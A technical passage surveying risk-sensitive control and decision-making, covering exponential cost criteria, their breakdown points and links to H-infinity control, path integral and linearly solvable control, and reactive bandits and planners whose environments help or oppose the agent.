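As β falls towards −1 in the one-step example, P̃ grows without limit and the gain approaches −1, which cancels the state completely. At β = −1 there is no solution. The term |β|w²/2 in the exponent grows as fast as −w²/2 falls, so the hump has no peak and the area under it is infinite. In the game, the opponent gains at least as much from a larger push as it loses to the penalty, so it pushes without limit. This happens for every command u, so every controller has an infinite cost and none is best. *Linear Exponential Quadratic Regulator*, a set of Stanford University course slides, calls this "neurotic breakdown". In general it happens as soon as P⁻¹ + βW has a zero or negative eigenvalue, and so is no longer positive definite, at any step of the recursion.

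At that point, the criterion no longer distinguishes a good controller from a bad one. The plant itself is unchanged, and the controller with gain −1/2 still has an average cost of 0.750 from x = 1, whatever the value of β.

The cooperative side never breaks down, because a quadratic cost cannot fall below zero. When β is positive, exp(−βC) lies between 0 and 1, so its average is finite. A helper can at best bring the cost to zero, while an opponent can raise it without limit. This asymmetry comes from the form of the cost. If (x + u + w)²/2 were a reward instead of a cost, the adversarial side would never break down and the cooperative side would break down at β = 1. When payoffs are bounded both above and below, as in the example of the robot on a tiled floor, neither side breaks down.

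Longer plans break down at values of β closer to zero. At β = −0.6 the example has a solution with one step to go, and the gain is −0.71. The recursion then gives P = 1.71, so P⁻¹ + β = 0.583 − 0.6 is negative and no controller exists for two steps. At β = −0.5 a solution exists for any finite number of steps, but only just. The gains with one, two and three steps to go are −0.667, −0.909 and −0.977, and they tend to −1, which is full cancellation. A one-step planner approaches that gain only when β is close to the value at which its own solution breaks down.

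### What a moderately pessimistic controller buys

Stanford University's slides compare three controllers on a chain of linked states. The designer cares only about where the last state finishes and about the effort spent on steering. Steering costs more further down the chain, where the noise is weaker. The slides write γ for −β. They judge each controller by its average cost, by the standard deviation of the cost, and by the exponential criterion at two settings, expressed as an equivalent sure cost:

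| β used in the design | Mean cost | Standard deviation | Sure-cost equivalent at β = −1.25 | Sure-cost equivalent at β = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.320 | 0.387 | 0.511 | 1.062 |
| −1.25 | 0.335 | 0.354 | 0.474 | 0.792 |
| −2 | 0.386 | 0.348 | 0.510 | 0.735 |

Going from β = 0 to β = −2 raises the mean cost by a fifth and cuts the standard deviation by a tenth. Most of that cut comes between 0 and −1.25, where the standard deviation falls by 8.4 per cent and the mean cost rises by 4.5 per cent. Going from −1.25 to −2 cuts the standard deviation by only another 1.9 per cent and raises the mean cost by another 15 per cent.

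The last column shows the benefit of the last step, which looks like a poor trade on mean and standard deviation alone. At β = −2, the small-β approximation, mean plus |β|/2 times the variance, gives 0.470 for the average-optimal controller, but the true value is 1.062. The difference comes from rare runs with very high cost, which barely affect the standard deviation. The most pessimistic controller reduces 1.062 to 0.735, mainly by making those runs rarer. Whether that justifies a mean cost one fifth higher depends on how bad such a run would be and on whether the designer trusts the Gaussian model that far into its tails.

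### The breakdown point and H-infinity control

The point of breakdown also connects the exponential cost to H-infinity control, which minimises the largest factor by which a system can amplify the energy of a disturbance. With noise of variance 1, the opponent gains half of x² + u², summed over time, minus a penalty of w²/(2|β|) for each push w. Suppose that under some controller the sum of x² + u² can never exceed g² times the sum of w². If g² is below 1/|β|, the total penalty for any pattern of pushes exceeds the gain, so the game has a finite value. If no controller can keep the ratio down to 1/|β|, the opponent can find a pattern with a positive net gain. Doubling the pushes quadruples that net gain, so the opponent can increase it without limit. Over a long horizon, breakdown therefore comes at β = −1/g², where g² is now the smallest ratio that any controller can achieve.

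The scalar example confirms this. A controller with gain −1 cancels the state at every step, so each push w appears once as a state of size w and once as a command of size w, and the ratio is exactly 2. The breakdown is therefore at β = −1/2, which matches the recursion. The average-optimal controller settles at a gain of −0.618, and a long steady push against it produces a ratio of 3.62. At β = −0.4, the long-run gain is −0.884 and the worst ratio is 2.28, below the 2.5 guaranteed for this β.

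Many controllers keep the ratio below 2.5, so the bound alone does not determine which one to use. Glover and Doyle (1988), in *Relations between H∞ and risk sensitive controllers*, showed that the one that minimises the exponential cost is the one that maximises an entropy integral, a sum over frequencies that drops sharply wherever the amplification comes near the bound. A designer who lowers β from zero therefore starts at the LQG controller and gets controllers with tighter and tighter guarantees, ending at the H-infinity optimum. There is no such guarantee when β is positive.

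The correspondence still holds when the controller cannot see the state and must estimate it from noisy measurements. There are then two Riccati equations, one for control and one for estimation. Another article by Glover and Doyle, *State-space formulae for all stabilizing controllers that satisfy an H∞-norm bound* (1988), uses such a pair to describe every controller that meets a given bound. According to *State-space solutions to standard H2 and H∞ control problems*, a controller with amplification below g exists only if both equations have positive definite solutions and the largest eigenvalue of the product of those solutions is below g². Shaiju and Petersen need the same kind of condition for the exponential cost, with 1/|β| in place of g².

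A pessimistic controller that works from state estimates also distorts them. In Shaiju and Petersen's formulas, the controller multiplies its estimate by the inverse of (I + βΣP), where Σ is the covariance of the estimation error, before applying the gain K. With P = 1, an error variance of 0.5 and β = −0.5, the factor is 4/3, so the controller behaves as if the state were a third further from the target than estimated. An optimistic controller with β = 1 multiplies the estimate by 2/3 and behaves as if the state were a third closer. The cost of an error thus affects the state value the controller acts on, which would not happen with a separate estimator designed only for accuracy.

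### Path integral control

The results so far depend on linear systems and quadratic costs. Van den Broek, Wiegerinck and Kappen (2010), in *Risk Sensitive Path Integral Control*, found a family of nonlinear problems with an equally simple solution for both signs of β. The drift and the state cost can be arbitrary, but noise and control must enter through the same channels, and the control cost must be quadratic. The noise covariance must also equal a constant λ times the inverse of the control cost matrix, so that control has a low cost in the directions where the noise is strong.

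Under these conditions an exponential change of variable turns the equation for the optimal value, normally a nonlinear partial differential equation, into a linear one. Let S be the utility that a run earns from its states, leaving out the cost of control, and let E₀ be an average over runs in which the controller does nothing. The value of controlling the system optimally is then

(1/κ) log E₀[exp(κS)], with κ = β + 1/λ.

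This is the certainty equivalent again, evaluated at κ instead of β. In principle, a designer can simulate many uncontrolled runs, average their exponentials and obtain both the value and the best command. Being able to steer changes the agent's value as much as adding 1/λ to its attitude β would if it could not steer. If β = −1/λ, the effects of the hostile opponent and the control cancel, and the optimal value is the plain average of S over uncontrolled runs. The agent still has to steer to get that value, because the opponent would otherwise lower it.

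Breakdown also differs here. For a system that drifts freely and is penalized at the end by half its squared distance from a target, with all constants equal to 1 and a time τ to go, the solution exists only if β is above −1 − 1/τ. As τ grows, that limit approaches −1, which is −1/λ, the point where hostility and control cancel. When τ is very small, a solution exists for almost any amount of pessimism.

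When the cost is bounded, there is no breakdown. Van den Broek and colleagues show that the value tends to that of the luckiest uncontrolled run as β goes to plus infinity (extreme optimism), and to that of the unluckiest as β goes to minus infinity (extreme pessimism). If these limits are finite, they are the same from every starting state. The controller then gains nothing by moving, whether it counts on luck or expects the worst, so the optimal command is zero at both extremes.

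So pessimism makes an agent act more only up to a point. Suppose that a harmful region costs 10 and that an agent drifting without control has a one-in-ten chance of ending up in it. With λ = 1, the formula of van den Broek and colleagues gives these forces for steering away, relative to the force at β = 0:

| β | Force away from the harmful region |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 9 |
| −1.3 | 20 |
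| −2 | 9 |
| −11 | 0.9 |

An agent with β = −11 is far more pessimistic than one with β = −1.3 but exerts less than a twentieth of the effort. A designer who judged caution by effort could not tell β = −1 from β = −2. In linear-quadratic problems, breakdown hides this decline in effort, because the criterion becomes infinite before the effort can start to fall.

van den Broek and colleagues also simulated an agent that starts on the border between a target worth 10 and a harmful region of the same width that costs 10. They ran it 1,000 times at each of β = 1, 0, −1 and −3. As β fell, the most common total cost rose and very costly runs became rarer, the same exchange as in the Stanford example. Attitude does not affect everything, though. When there are two targets, the agent does best to steer between them at first and choose one late, since the noise may carry it towards either for free.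 Provided that κ is large and positive, the moment of choice is the same for every β, and only the force of the steering changes.

### A family of control costs, and the point where the opponent wins

Dvijotham and Todorov (2011), in *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control*, carried these results over to systems with discrete states and steps. Their controller chooses the probabilities of the next state directly. Left alone, the system would follow passive probabilities π₀, and the controller pays for the distance between π₀ and its own choice π. At β = 0 the price is a KL divergence. For other attitudes they replace it with a Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order r. In their scaling it is

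D_r(p ‖ q) = 1/(r(r − 1)) × log Σ p(y)^r q(y)^(1−r),

and it tends to the KL divergence from q to p as r goes to 0 and from p to q as r goes to 1. The price of control is D_r(π₀ ‖ π) with r = −β. With this price, the equation for the optimal value stays linear at every β after an exponential change of variable.

The drawback of this convenience is that the control cost now changes with the attitude, so comparing two values of β does not compare attitudes alone. Dvijotham and Todorov defend the choice partly by noting that all orders agree for Gaussian distributions with the same covariance. In the continuous-time limit, where each small step is Gaussian, the difference disappears and their results become those of path integral control.

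Their version of the game shows plainly how the two players share the outcome. Let G(y) be the utility that the agent can expect from state y onwards. The controller moves first and chooses probabilities proportional to π₀(y) exp(G(y)), which favour good states. The second player sees this choice and multiplies it by exp(βG(y)), paying the usual penalty per nat. The agent therefore plans for transitions proportional to

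π₀(y) exp((1 + β) G(y)).

Suppose the passive system has two possible next states, worth 1 and 0, and reaches each with probability 0.5. The controller alone raises the probability of the better state to 0.731. A helper with β = 1 raises it further to 0.881, while an opponent with β = −0.5 lowers it to 0.622. At β = −1 the opponent cancels the controller's effect, returning the probability to 0.5. At β = −2 it falls to 0.269, which is worse than under the passive system. Dvijotham and Todorov say that the adversary dominates the game once β is below −1. The threshold β = −1 is the point κ = 0 of path integral control with λ = 1, reached from the other direction.

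The domination occurs only in the agent's plan; in the real system, the next state is drawn from the controller's probabilities. With one step left, these are 0.731 and 0.269 at every β, because the change in the control cost offsets the change in attitude. Over several steps, β alters behaviour because it changes the value G that the controller assigns to later states.

Small changes in β can change the controller's behavior. Dvijotham and Todorov simulated a point mass on a landscape with two hills, where the cost is lower at higher positions and random pushes can knock the mass off. One hill is slightly taller but steep, and the other is lower and broad. At β = 0.1 the mass spent most of its time on the tall hill, at β = −0.1 it stayed on the broad one, and at β = 0 it divided its time about equally. The researchers had designed the two hills to be nearly equal in value, which is why such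 small values of β could change where the mass stayed. Computing the solution on a grid of 101 by 101 states took about half a second.

The most recent result uses the Rényi divergence differently, to measure how close the actual distribution of whole runs is to an ideal one. In *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization*, Kataoka, Teranishi and Fujisaki (2026) construct the ideal distribution by reweighting uncontrolled runs so that low-cost runs are exponentially more likely. They prove that a controller with an exponential cost solves the same problem as one that minimises this divergence, although the two controllers' commands differ by a constant factor. Pessimism corresponds to an order above 1, which heavily penalises any chance of a run that is very unlikely under the ideal distribution. Optimism corresponds to an order between 0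 and 1, which tolerates such runs. An earlier method of this kind, built on KL divergence and an explicit opponent, covered only pessimism.

The proof requires noise and control to act through the same channels, and noise and control cost to be linked as in path integral control. For a system whose noise and control cost are given, with link constant λ as before, the order is 1/(1 + λβ). With λ = 1, it is 1/2 at β = 1, 1 at β = 0 and 2 at β = −0.5, and it goes to infinity as β falls to −1. The equivalence therefore covers every degree of optimism, but pessimism only up to the point where the opponent would match the controller. Kataoka and colleagues observe that pessimism lowers the weight on control cost in their formula, which would explain why a pessimistic controller exerts more effort. That holds if the designer keeps the ideal distribution fixed while changing β. On a given system,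 the weight on control cost is also fixed, so the ideal distribution has to change, favoring low-cost runs less as β falls.

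## Environments that react to the agent's strategy

The difference between knowing an agent's strategy and seeing its action matters whenever the agent randomises. For example, a goalkeeper who has studied a striker's penalties knows how often she shoots to the left, but not where the next shot will go. In control theory, the second player responds to a command that the controller has already given. Ortega and Legg instead base their definition of attitude on knowledge of the strategy. They say that an environment has an attitude if its behaviour shifts with the agent's private strategy, in a direction that raises or lowers the agent's utility.

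Their illustration uses four bandits, which are slot machines with several arms. In each round the bandit secretly puts a reward of 1 behind one of two arms, and the agent pulls one. By default, every bandit chooses arm 1 with probability 0.4 and arm 2 with probability 0.6. The agent plays 1,000 rounds in each of two ways. It either flips a fair coin every time, or pulls arm 1 for 500 rounds and then arm 2 for 500. Both ways give each arm about 500 pulls, but the average rewards differ:

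| Bandit | β | Coin flips | Arm 1 for certain | Arm 2 for certain | 500 rounds of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, indifferent | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| B, cooperative | 1 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| C, adversarial | −1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| D, very adversarial | −2 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Bandit A gives the same reward whether or not the agent is predictable. When the agent is predictable, B moves the reward towards the arm the agent is about to pull, and C and D move it away from that arm.

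Luck cannot explain these gaps, since chance typically moves an average over 1,000 rounds by about 0.016 and bandit C's two averages are 0.22 apart. A low reward doesn't show that a bandit is hostile. A bandit that gave a reward in one round in ten on either arm would be worse for the agent than bandit D, but it would still be indifferent because no change of strategy would alter its behaviour. For the same reason, a record of one strategy isn't enough to identify a bandit's attitude. An agent that always pulls arm 2 averages 0.36 from bandit C, and it would average the same from an indifferent bandit whose default put the reward there 36 per cent of the time.

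An opponent whose payoffs are unrelated to the agent's is harder to classify. Suppose the bandit's owner, for business reasons, puts the reward behind arm 1 in 80 per cent of rounds whenever the agent is predictable. This helps an agent that always pulls arm 1 and hurts one that always pulls arm 2. No single β describes how this bandit reacts to the agent's strategy, because helping the first agent requires a positive β and hurting the second requires a negative one.

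β also differs from a measure of goodwill. In *Multiplayer Bandit Learning, from Competition to Cooperation* (2019), each player's utility is its own reward plus λ times the other player's, where λ runs from −1 (a zero-sum game) to 1 (full cooperation). λ describes what the players want, while β describes what the environment does. A bitter enemy who knows nothing about the agent's strategy has a λ of −1 but a β of 0, because it cannot react to what it doesn't know.

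### The objective

Let p_A be the agent's strategy and q_A its default, and let p_E and q_E be the same for the environment, so that q_E is the nominal model. Ortega and Legg combine the two players in one objective,

J = Σ p_A(x) p_E(y) U(x, y) − (1/α) D(p_A ‖ q_A) − (1/β) D(p_E ‖ q_E),

where the sum runs over all pairs of an agent's action x and an environment's move y. The first term is the agent's expected utility. The second charges the agent 1/α for every nat by which it departs from its default, so an agent with α = 0 cannot move at all and one with a very large α plays its best response.

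The third term is the same penalty for departing from the nominal model as before, and its sign determines whether the environment maximizes or minimizes J. The KL divergence is convex in p_E, with its minimum at the nominal model. When β is positive, the minus sign makes J concave, and the environment chooses the p_E that maximizes it. When β is negative, the two minus signs cancel, so J is convex and the environment minimizes it.

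Setting the derivatives to zero gives the best responses:

- p_A(x) ∝ q_A(x) exp(α Σ p_E(y) U(x, y)), summed over y;
- p_E(y) ∝ q_E(y) exp(β Σ p_A(x) U(x, y)), summed over x.

The second line is the tilted distribution again, but the exponent now contains the agent's average utility over everything it might do. Suppose the agent always pulls arm 2 of bandit C. It gets 1 if the reward is there, so that placement's weight falls from 0.6 to 0.6/e = 0.221, while the other placement's weight stays at 0.4. Dividing 0.221 by the total of 0.621 gives the 0.36 in the table. If the agent flips a coin, each placement gives it 0.5 on average, so both weights change by the same factor and the bandit stays at its default for every β.

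Ortega and Legg relate the penalties to how much information each player uses. Suppose both players learn some background fact, such as the record of earlier games, before they choose. If a player's default is its average strategy over all such facts, then the average KL divergence from that default is the mutual information, in nats, between the fact and the player's choice. On this reading, β limits how much the environment's choice can depend on what it has learned about the agent.

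### Why an adversary makes the agent randomise

For negative β, an agent can gain by mixing its actions if the environment sees only its strategy before responding. The value of a strategy is then the minimum, over the environment's possible responses, of an expression that is linear in the strategy. A minimum of linear functions is concave, so a mixture is worth at least the average of its parts and often more. If the environment saw each action before responding, a mixture would be worth exactly that average, which is never better than the best single action. Against bandit C, arm 1 alone is worth 0.291 and arm 2 alone 0.477, counting the bandit's penalty in the agent's favour as J does. Choosing each arm with equal probability is worth 0.500, and the best mixture, which pulls arm 2 in 70.3 per cent of rounds, is worth 0.520.

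For positive β the minimum becomes a maximum and the value is convex in the agent's strategy. No mixture of actions then beats the best single action, because a cooperative environment can help a predictable agent more easily. The "friend or foe" test in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) covers both extremes and the middle of the range: a friend places the rewards in one room, a foe in another and chance in a third. The agent has to randomise in the foe's room to avoid exploitation.

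An agent loses a lot of reward if it wrongly treats an environment as hostile or wrongly trusts it. If it chooses arms by coin flip against bandit B, in case B is hostile, it earns 0.50 when it could have earned 0.80. If it trusts bandit D and always pulls arm 2, it earns 0.17.

Where does the 70.3 per cent come from? Ortega and Legg prove that in equilibrium, when each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, all the actions a player uses have the same net payoff. For the agent, the net payoff of action x is

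α Σ p_E(y) U(x, y) − log [p_A(x) / q_A(x)].

If one action had a higher net payoff than another, the agent could improve J by moving a little probability to it. As α grows, the logarithm matters less, leaving the game theory rule that all actions in a mixed equilibrium have equal payoffs. The arms of bandit C have equal payoffs when it places the reward behind each half the time. To shift the bandit to these probabilities from its default of 0.4 for arm 1 and 0.6 for arm 2, the agent has to pull arm 1 with probability 0.297 and arm 2 with probability 0.703, a difference of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405.

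This equilibrium does not maximise the reward that the agent collects. When the agent pulls arm 2 in 70.3 per cent of rounds, it collects 0.500 per round. The other 0.020 of its value is the bandit's penalty, which the agent does not receive. If it pulled arm 2 in only 60 per cent of rounds, the bandit would put the reward there 55 per cent of the time, and the agent would collect 0.510. An agent that compares arms would lose this small gain. Arm 2 would yield 0.55 per pull and arm 1 only 0.45, so the agent would shift towards arm 2, and the bandit would put the reward there less often, until the advantage disappeared at 70.3 per cent.

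The same difficulty arises in other settings where the environment depends on the policy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites a 2021 proof by Bell and colleagues that agents which learn the value of each action can converge only to ratifiable policies, meaning those that still look best once the environment has responded to them. The 60 per cent strategy is not ratifiable, so to find it and keep to it, an agent has to evaluate whole strategies, including the reactions they provoke.

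### Finding the equilibrium

An equilibrium always exists, because the pair of best responses is a continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself, and by Brouwer's theorem every such map has a fixed point. Finding the equilibrium by following the slope of J, uphill for one player and downhill for the other, is numerically fragile, especially when α or β is near zero. Having the players switch to their best responses in turn can also fail. In the two-armed game with even defaults, each round of switching multiplies a small deviation from the coin-flip equilibrium by αβ/4. At α = 20 and β = −20 the factor is −100, and the players swing from one arm to the other.

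Ortega and Legg therefore let each player move only part of the way. Each action has a score, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. The agent's update is

new score = (1 − η) × old score + η × (log q_A(x) + α × expected payoff of x),

and the environment then does the same with q_E and β. In the example with even defaults, a deviation dies out if η is below 2/(1 + ½√|αβ|), which is 0.18 at α = 20 and β = −20. In one of their own tests, the agent's default puts 0.9 on arm 1 and the environment's puts 0.9 on arm 2. With α = 10 and β = −10, the equilibrium has the agent pulling arm 1 with probability 0.42 and the environment placing the reward there with probability 0.37. The agent has given up most of its habit, because a strong adversary would exploit it.

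Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) study magnetic mirror descent in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*. For a choice among discrete actions, the algorithm uses this update with the variables renamed, except that both players move simultaneously. They prove that in two-player zero-sum games, with small enough steps, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. The result also covers non-uniform defaults.

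In the adversarial case, where β is negative, there is only one equilibrium. J is strictly concave in the agent's strategy and strictly convex in the environment's, so it has exactly one saddle point, whatever the payoffs and defaults. Uniqueness also holds for zero-sum networks of many players. Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, show that a common learning rule always converges to the unique equilibrium of these networks, even when the players explore at different rates, which corresponds to unequal α and |β|. Ma (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games*, proves uniqueness directly for such networks and notes that the same games can have several equilibria when the players are not penalized for departing from their defaults.

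### Arms with different spreads

The agent's choice depends on predictability when there are only two possible rewards, and also on variance when payoffs vary more widely. Ortega and Legg tested a bandit with four arms whose payoffs follow truncated Gaussian distributions. The means rise in equal steps from −0.2 to 0.2 while the standard deviations fall from 2 to 1, so the arm with the highest mean also has the lowest variance. They kept α at 30 and moved β from −3 to 3. When β was near zero, the agent mostly pulled the arm with the highest mean. Against an adversary, it spread its pulls over several arms. With a helper, it settled on a single arm, switching to arms with higher variance as β rose.

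The reason is that, as with the noise in the control problems, a larger variance lowers the penalty for a given shift. The same penalty moves an arm with σ = 2 twice as far as an arm with σ = 1. If the agent pulls an arm with probability p, the environment's best response shifts that arm's mean by βpσ². For Gaussians without truncation, and an agent with a very large α, this gives:

| Mean | Standard deviation | Share of pulls at β = −2 | Average payoff at β = 1 if the agent always pulls it |
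|---|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | 2.00 | 8% | 3.80 |
| −0.07 | 1.67 | 14% | 2.71 |
| 0.07 | 1.33 | 26% | 1.84 |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 52% | 1.20 |

When the agent spreads its pulls at β = −2, the adversary lowers the mean of every arm to −0.85. If the agent pulled only the most precise arm, the adversary would concentrate on it and lower its mean to −1.8, so spreading the pulls halves the loss. The agent spreads its pulls only when β is below −0.13. As β goes to minus infinity, the means stop mattering and each arm's share of the pulls becomes inversely proportional to its variance. When the environment is cooperative, an arm that the agent always pulls is again worth its mean plus β/2 times its variance, so the arm with the highest variance overtakes the most precise one at β = 0.27.

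*Reactive bandits with attitude* (Ortega, Kim and Lee, 2015) introduced this model and derived the best long-run strategy for Gaussian arms at different values of a single attitude parameter. At the fully adversarial end, this strategy matches the Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game. A poster for the same work shows that the best arm changes with the parameter, and that the arm with the highest variance is best at the cooperative extreme. Ortega, Kim and Lee also ran UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm that pulls the arm with the highest plausible mean given the data so far. Its pulls did not converge to the best proportions, but those of their own method, which estimates the attitude parameter as it plays, did. UCB1 assumes that an arm's payoffs don't depend on how often the agent intends to pull it, which is false for a reactive bandit.

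### A classifier with reactive labels

The last experiment in *Modeling Friends and Foes* replaces the arms with classifiers. Twenty-five points lie on a square grid, and the agent chooses one of 625 possible settings for a straight line that divides them into two classes. The environment labels the points by choosing from the same 625 settings, and by default it favours labellings close to one particular line. The agent's utility is the number of points it classifies correctly.

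Ortega and Legg first trained the agent against fixed labels and then froze it, as if an attacker had obtained a finished classifier. At β = −0.1, the environment shifted the labels of one class towards the classifier's dividing line, which raised the error somewhat. At β = −1, it flipped the labels, and the classifier got nearly every point wrong. Values of β closer to zero than those used for the bandits can have a large effect here because utility runs up to 25. At β = −1, a labelling on which the agent gets every point wrong gains a factor of e²⁵, about 70 billion, over one on which it gets every point right, compared with a factor of about 12 at β = −0.1.

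When the agent could react as well, with α = 10, it randomised slightly among classifiers and did much better, since no labelling can make several classifiers all completely wrong if they disagree. With a cooperative environment at β = 1, both sides narrowed their choices until the classifier matched nearly all the labels.

### Several equilibria with a helpful environment

In the cooperative case J has a peak in each player's strategy when the other's is fixed, but it can have several peaks when both strategies vary. The two-armed game with even defaults shows when this happens. Let u be the agent's probability of pulling arm 1 minus its probability of pulling arm 2, and let v be the same difference for the location of the reward. The best responses become

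u = tanh(αv/2) and v = tanh(βu/2),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and has slope 1 at zero. Substituting the second into the first gives

u = tanh((α/2) tanh(βu/2)).

One solution is always u = 0, where both players flip coins. For positive β, the right-hand side has slope αβ/4 at zero and flattens out on either side. If αβ is at most 4, it is below u for every positive u, so there is no other solution. If αβ is above 4, it is above u for small positive u but stays below 1, so it crosses u exactly once at a positive value and, by symmetry, once at a negative value. The game then has three equilibria: both players favour arm 1, both favour arm 2, or both flip coins. If β is negative, the right-hand side falls as u rises, so u = 0 is the only solution.

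Below the threshold, the helper does not improve the agent's reward. With α = β = 1.9, the players earn 0.50, the same as if the environment were indifferent. With α = β = 3, if both favor the same arm, each puts probability 0.93 on it and the agent earns 0.87. The agent earns only 0.13 if it favors arm 1 while the helper favors arm 2, which is about what a predictable agent earns against the very adversarial bandit D. A helper that can observe the agent's current strategy will favor whichever arm the agent does. A mismatch is more likely when the helper relies on a forecast, or when the two sides compute their equilibrium separately, because β is 3 in both equilibria and so does not determine which one they choose.

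The outcome can then depend on which player the algorithm updates first, which is an arbitrary choice. Ortega and Legg's iteration updates the agent first. In the test where the two defaults put 0.9 on opposite arms, now with α = β = 10, the agent therefore moves away from its default slightly sooner, and both players end on arm 2. They would end on arm 1 if the environment updated first.

A cooperative environment that reacts to the agent's strategy can still leave the agent in the worse of two equilibria. Bandit B gives a reward of 0.80 to an agent that always pulls arm 2 and 0.64 to one that always pulls arm 1. But while the agent keeps pulling arm 1, arm 2 appears to yield only 0.36, because the bandit has shifted the reward toward arm 1. An agent that compares the arms therefore sees no reason to switch. The four-armed Gaussian bandit has the same problem. At β = 1, an agent that always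 pulls the most precise arm gets 1.20. The widest arm appears to yield −0.20, but would yield 3.80 if the agent committed to it.

Other work on coordination games, in which players gain by matching each other, finds the same pattern. Gavin, Cao and Paarporn (2024), in *An Analysis of Logit Learning with the r-Lambert Function*, prove that coordination games with two strategies have one equilibrium when the players' rationality is low and three when it is high. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) lets the two players differ in rationality and finds that, for any given rationality of one player, the equilibrium is unique when the other's is low enough. The boundary between one equilibrium and several generally has no closed formula, and αβ = 4 is an exception that depends on the game's symmetry. With bandit B's uneven default and β = 1, the equilibrium at arm 1 exists only if α is above about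 11.3.

An agent with α = 30 that is stuck at the worse equilibrium, on arm 1, could cross that boundary by lowering its α to 10 for a while, which makes it play more randomly. The equilibrium at arm 1 then disappears, and both players drift towards arm 2. They stay there when the agent raises α to 30 again, so the agent ends up with a reward of 0.80 instead of 0.64. *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games* (2010) describes a similar manoeuvre with taxes, in which gradually changing the rates and then restoring the old ones leaves both players better off.

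The manoeuvre doesn't always lead to the better equilibrium. In a stag hunt, two hunters share a large prize if both go after the stag, but either can catch a hare alone. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2020) finds that in games like this, a large enough burst of random play by either player takes both to the risk-dominant equilibrium, the safer one for a player unsure what the other will do. When hunting hare is the safer choice, the burst moves a pair of successful stag hunters to the smaller prize.

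## Planning over many steps

A robot crossing a floor makes dozens of moves, and each move changes which tile can push it next. Fully pessimistic and fully optimistic planners for such problems existed before anyone used β to cover the range between them.

In a robust Markov decision process, the designer supplies an ambiguity set P(s, a) of possible transition probabilities for every state s and action a. The robot plans for the worst member of each set:

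V(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where R is the reward for the move, γ the discount factor and V(s) the value of standing in state s. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, proved that the main results of ordinary dynamic programming, which solves a long problem by working backwards one step at a time, carry over to this equation when the ambiguity sets for different states and actions are independent of each other.

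*Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games* (Littman, 2001) deals with a second player instead of an uncertain model. The learner estimates from experience the value Q(s, x, y) of taking action x in state s while the other player takes y. It must be told in advance whether the other player is a friend or a foe, with no setting in between. With a friend, the value of the state is the largest Q(s, x, y) over both players' actions. With a foe, it is the most the learner can guarantee by randomising, which is the max over mixed strategies p of the min over y of Σ p(x) Q(s, x, y), summed over x.

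### Value iteration with α and β

Grau-Moya and colleagues fill in the range with a planner that has both an agent parameter α and an attitude parameter β. The robot doesn't know the transition probabilities θ for a chance tile, but it has a belief μ about them. Starting from any guess F for the value of each state, the planner repeats two steps:

1. G(s, a) = (1/β) log E[exp(β Σ θ(s′) (R(s, a, s′) + γF(s′)))], averaging over θ with the belief μ;
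2. new F(s) = (1/α) log Σ q_A(a | s) exp(αG(s, a)), summing over actions, where q_A is the default policy.

Step 1 is the certainty equivalent of an action, with β applied to the belief about the model rather than to the push. Step 2 is the value of choosing among actions with a penalty of 1/α per nat of KL divergence from the default policy q_A. The resulting policy chooses action a with probability proportional to q_A(a | s) exp(αG(s, a)).

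The method reduces to familiar planners in limiting cases. With a very large α and β near zero, the robot maximises expected reward under its belief, as a Bayesian planner does. If β goes to minus infinity instead, step 1 returns the worst value under any θ in the belief's support, as in the robust equation above. If the belief puts all its weight on one θ, β has no effect and a large α gives standard value iteration.

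The iteration always converges. If the current F is wrong by at most d in any state, then R + γF is wrong by at most γd. A certainty equivalent changes by no more than the largest change in the payoffs inside it, because the penalties do not depend on F and cancel when we compare two guesses. Steps 1 and 2 therefore keep the error within γd, so each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, rewards no larger than 1 and a starting guess of zero, 66 sweeps bring every value within 0.01 of the answer for any α and β.

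### Four routes across a grid

In their first experiment, Grau-Moya and colleagues gave the robot a uniform belief, a uniform default policy and no data about the chance tiles. They set β to 400 or −400, which is close to best-case or worst-case planning, respectively, when rewards are at most 1.

| α | β | Route |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 400 | broad corridor at the bottom, counting on the chance tiles |
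| 3 | −400 | broad corridor at the top |
| 11 | 400 | narrow corridor at the bottom, across two chance tiles |
| 11 | −400 | narrow corridor at the top, with no chance tiles |

β decides between top and bottom, and α decides between broad and narrow. A robot with a low α sometimes steps the wrong way, so it needs room. If stepping into a hole is worth 1.5 less than stepping forward, a robot with α = 3 is 90 times less likely to do it, and one with α = 11 about 15 million times less likely. The planner allows for this clumsiness because each F already includes the randomness of later moves.

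The researchers then ran each policy for 20,000 steps in a friendly world and in an unfriendly one, where every chance tile pushed the robot in a fixed direction with probability 0.999. The precise pessimist's route avoids the chance tiles, so it works in both worlds. The precise optimist's route is the shortest of all, but it depends on two pushes that occur only in the friendly world. The experiment compares where the robots went, but it does not establish how much reward a moderate β would have earned, because it used only the extreme values of ±400.

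### Optimism as a reason to explore

In the second experiment, the robot made 300 moves. It counted the pushes it received, updated its belief and replanned after every move. Grau-Moya and colleagues compared β = 0.2, 5 and 20 with α fixed at 12, and α = 5, 8 and 12 with β fixed at 0.2.

Lowering α or raising β made the robot visit more chance tiles. A low α makes every move more random, even after there is nothing left to learn, so the robot could end up with less reward. A high β attracts the robot only to tiles it is unsure about, and the attraction fades as the counts grow. But high values of β also made the robot persist with bad policies, and the robot with the lowest β did better at the very start of learning.

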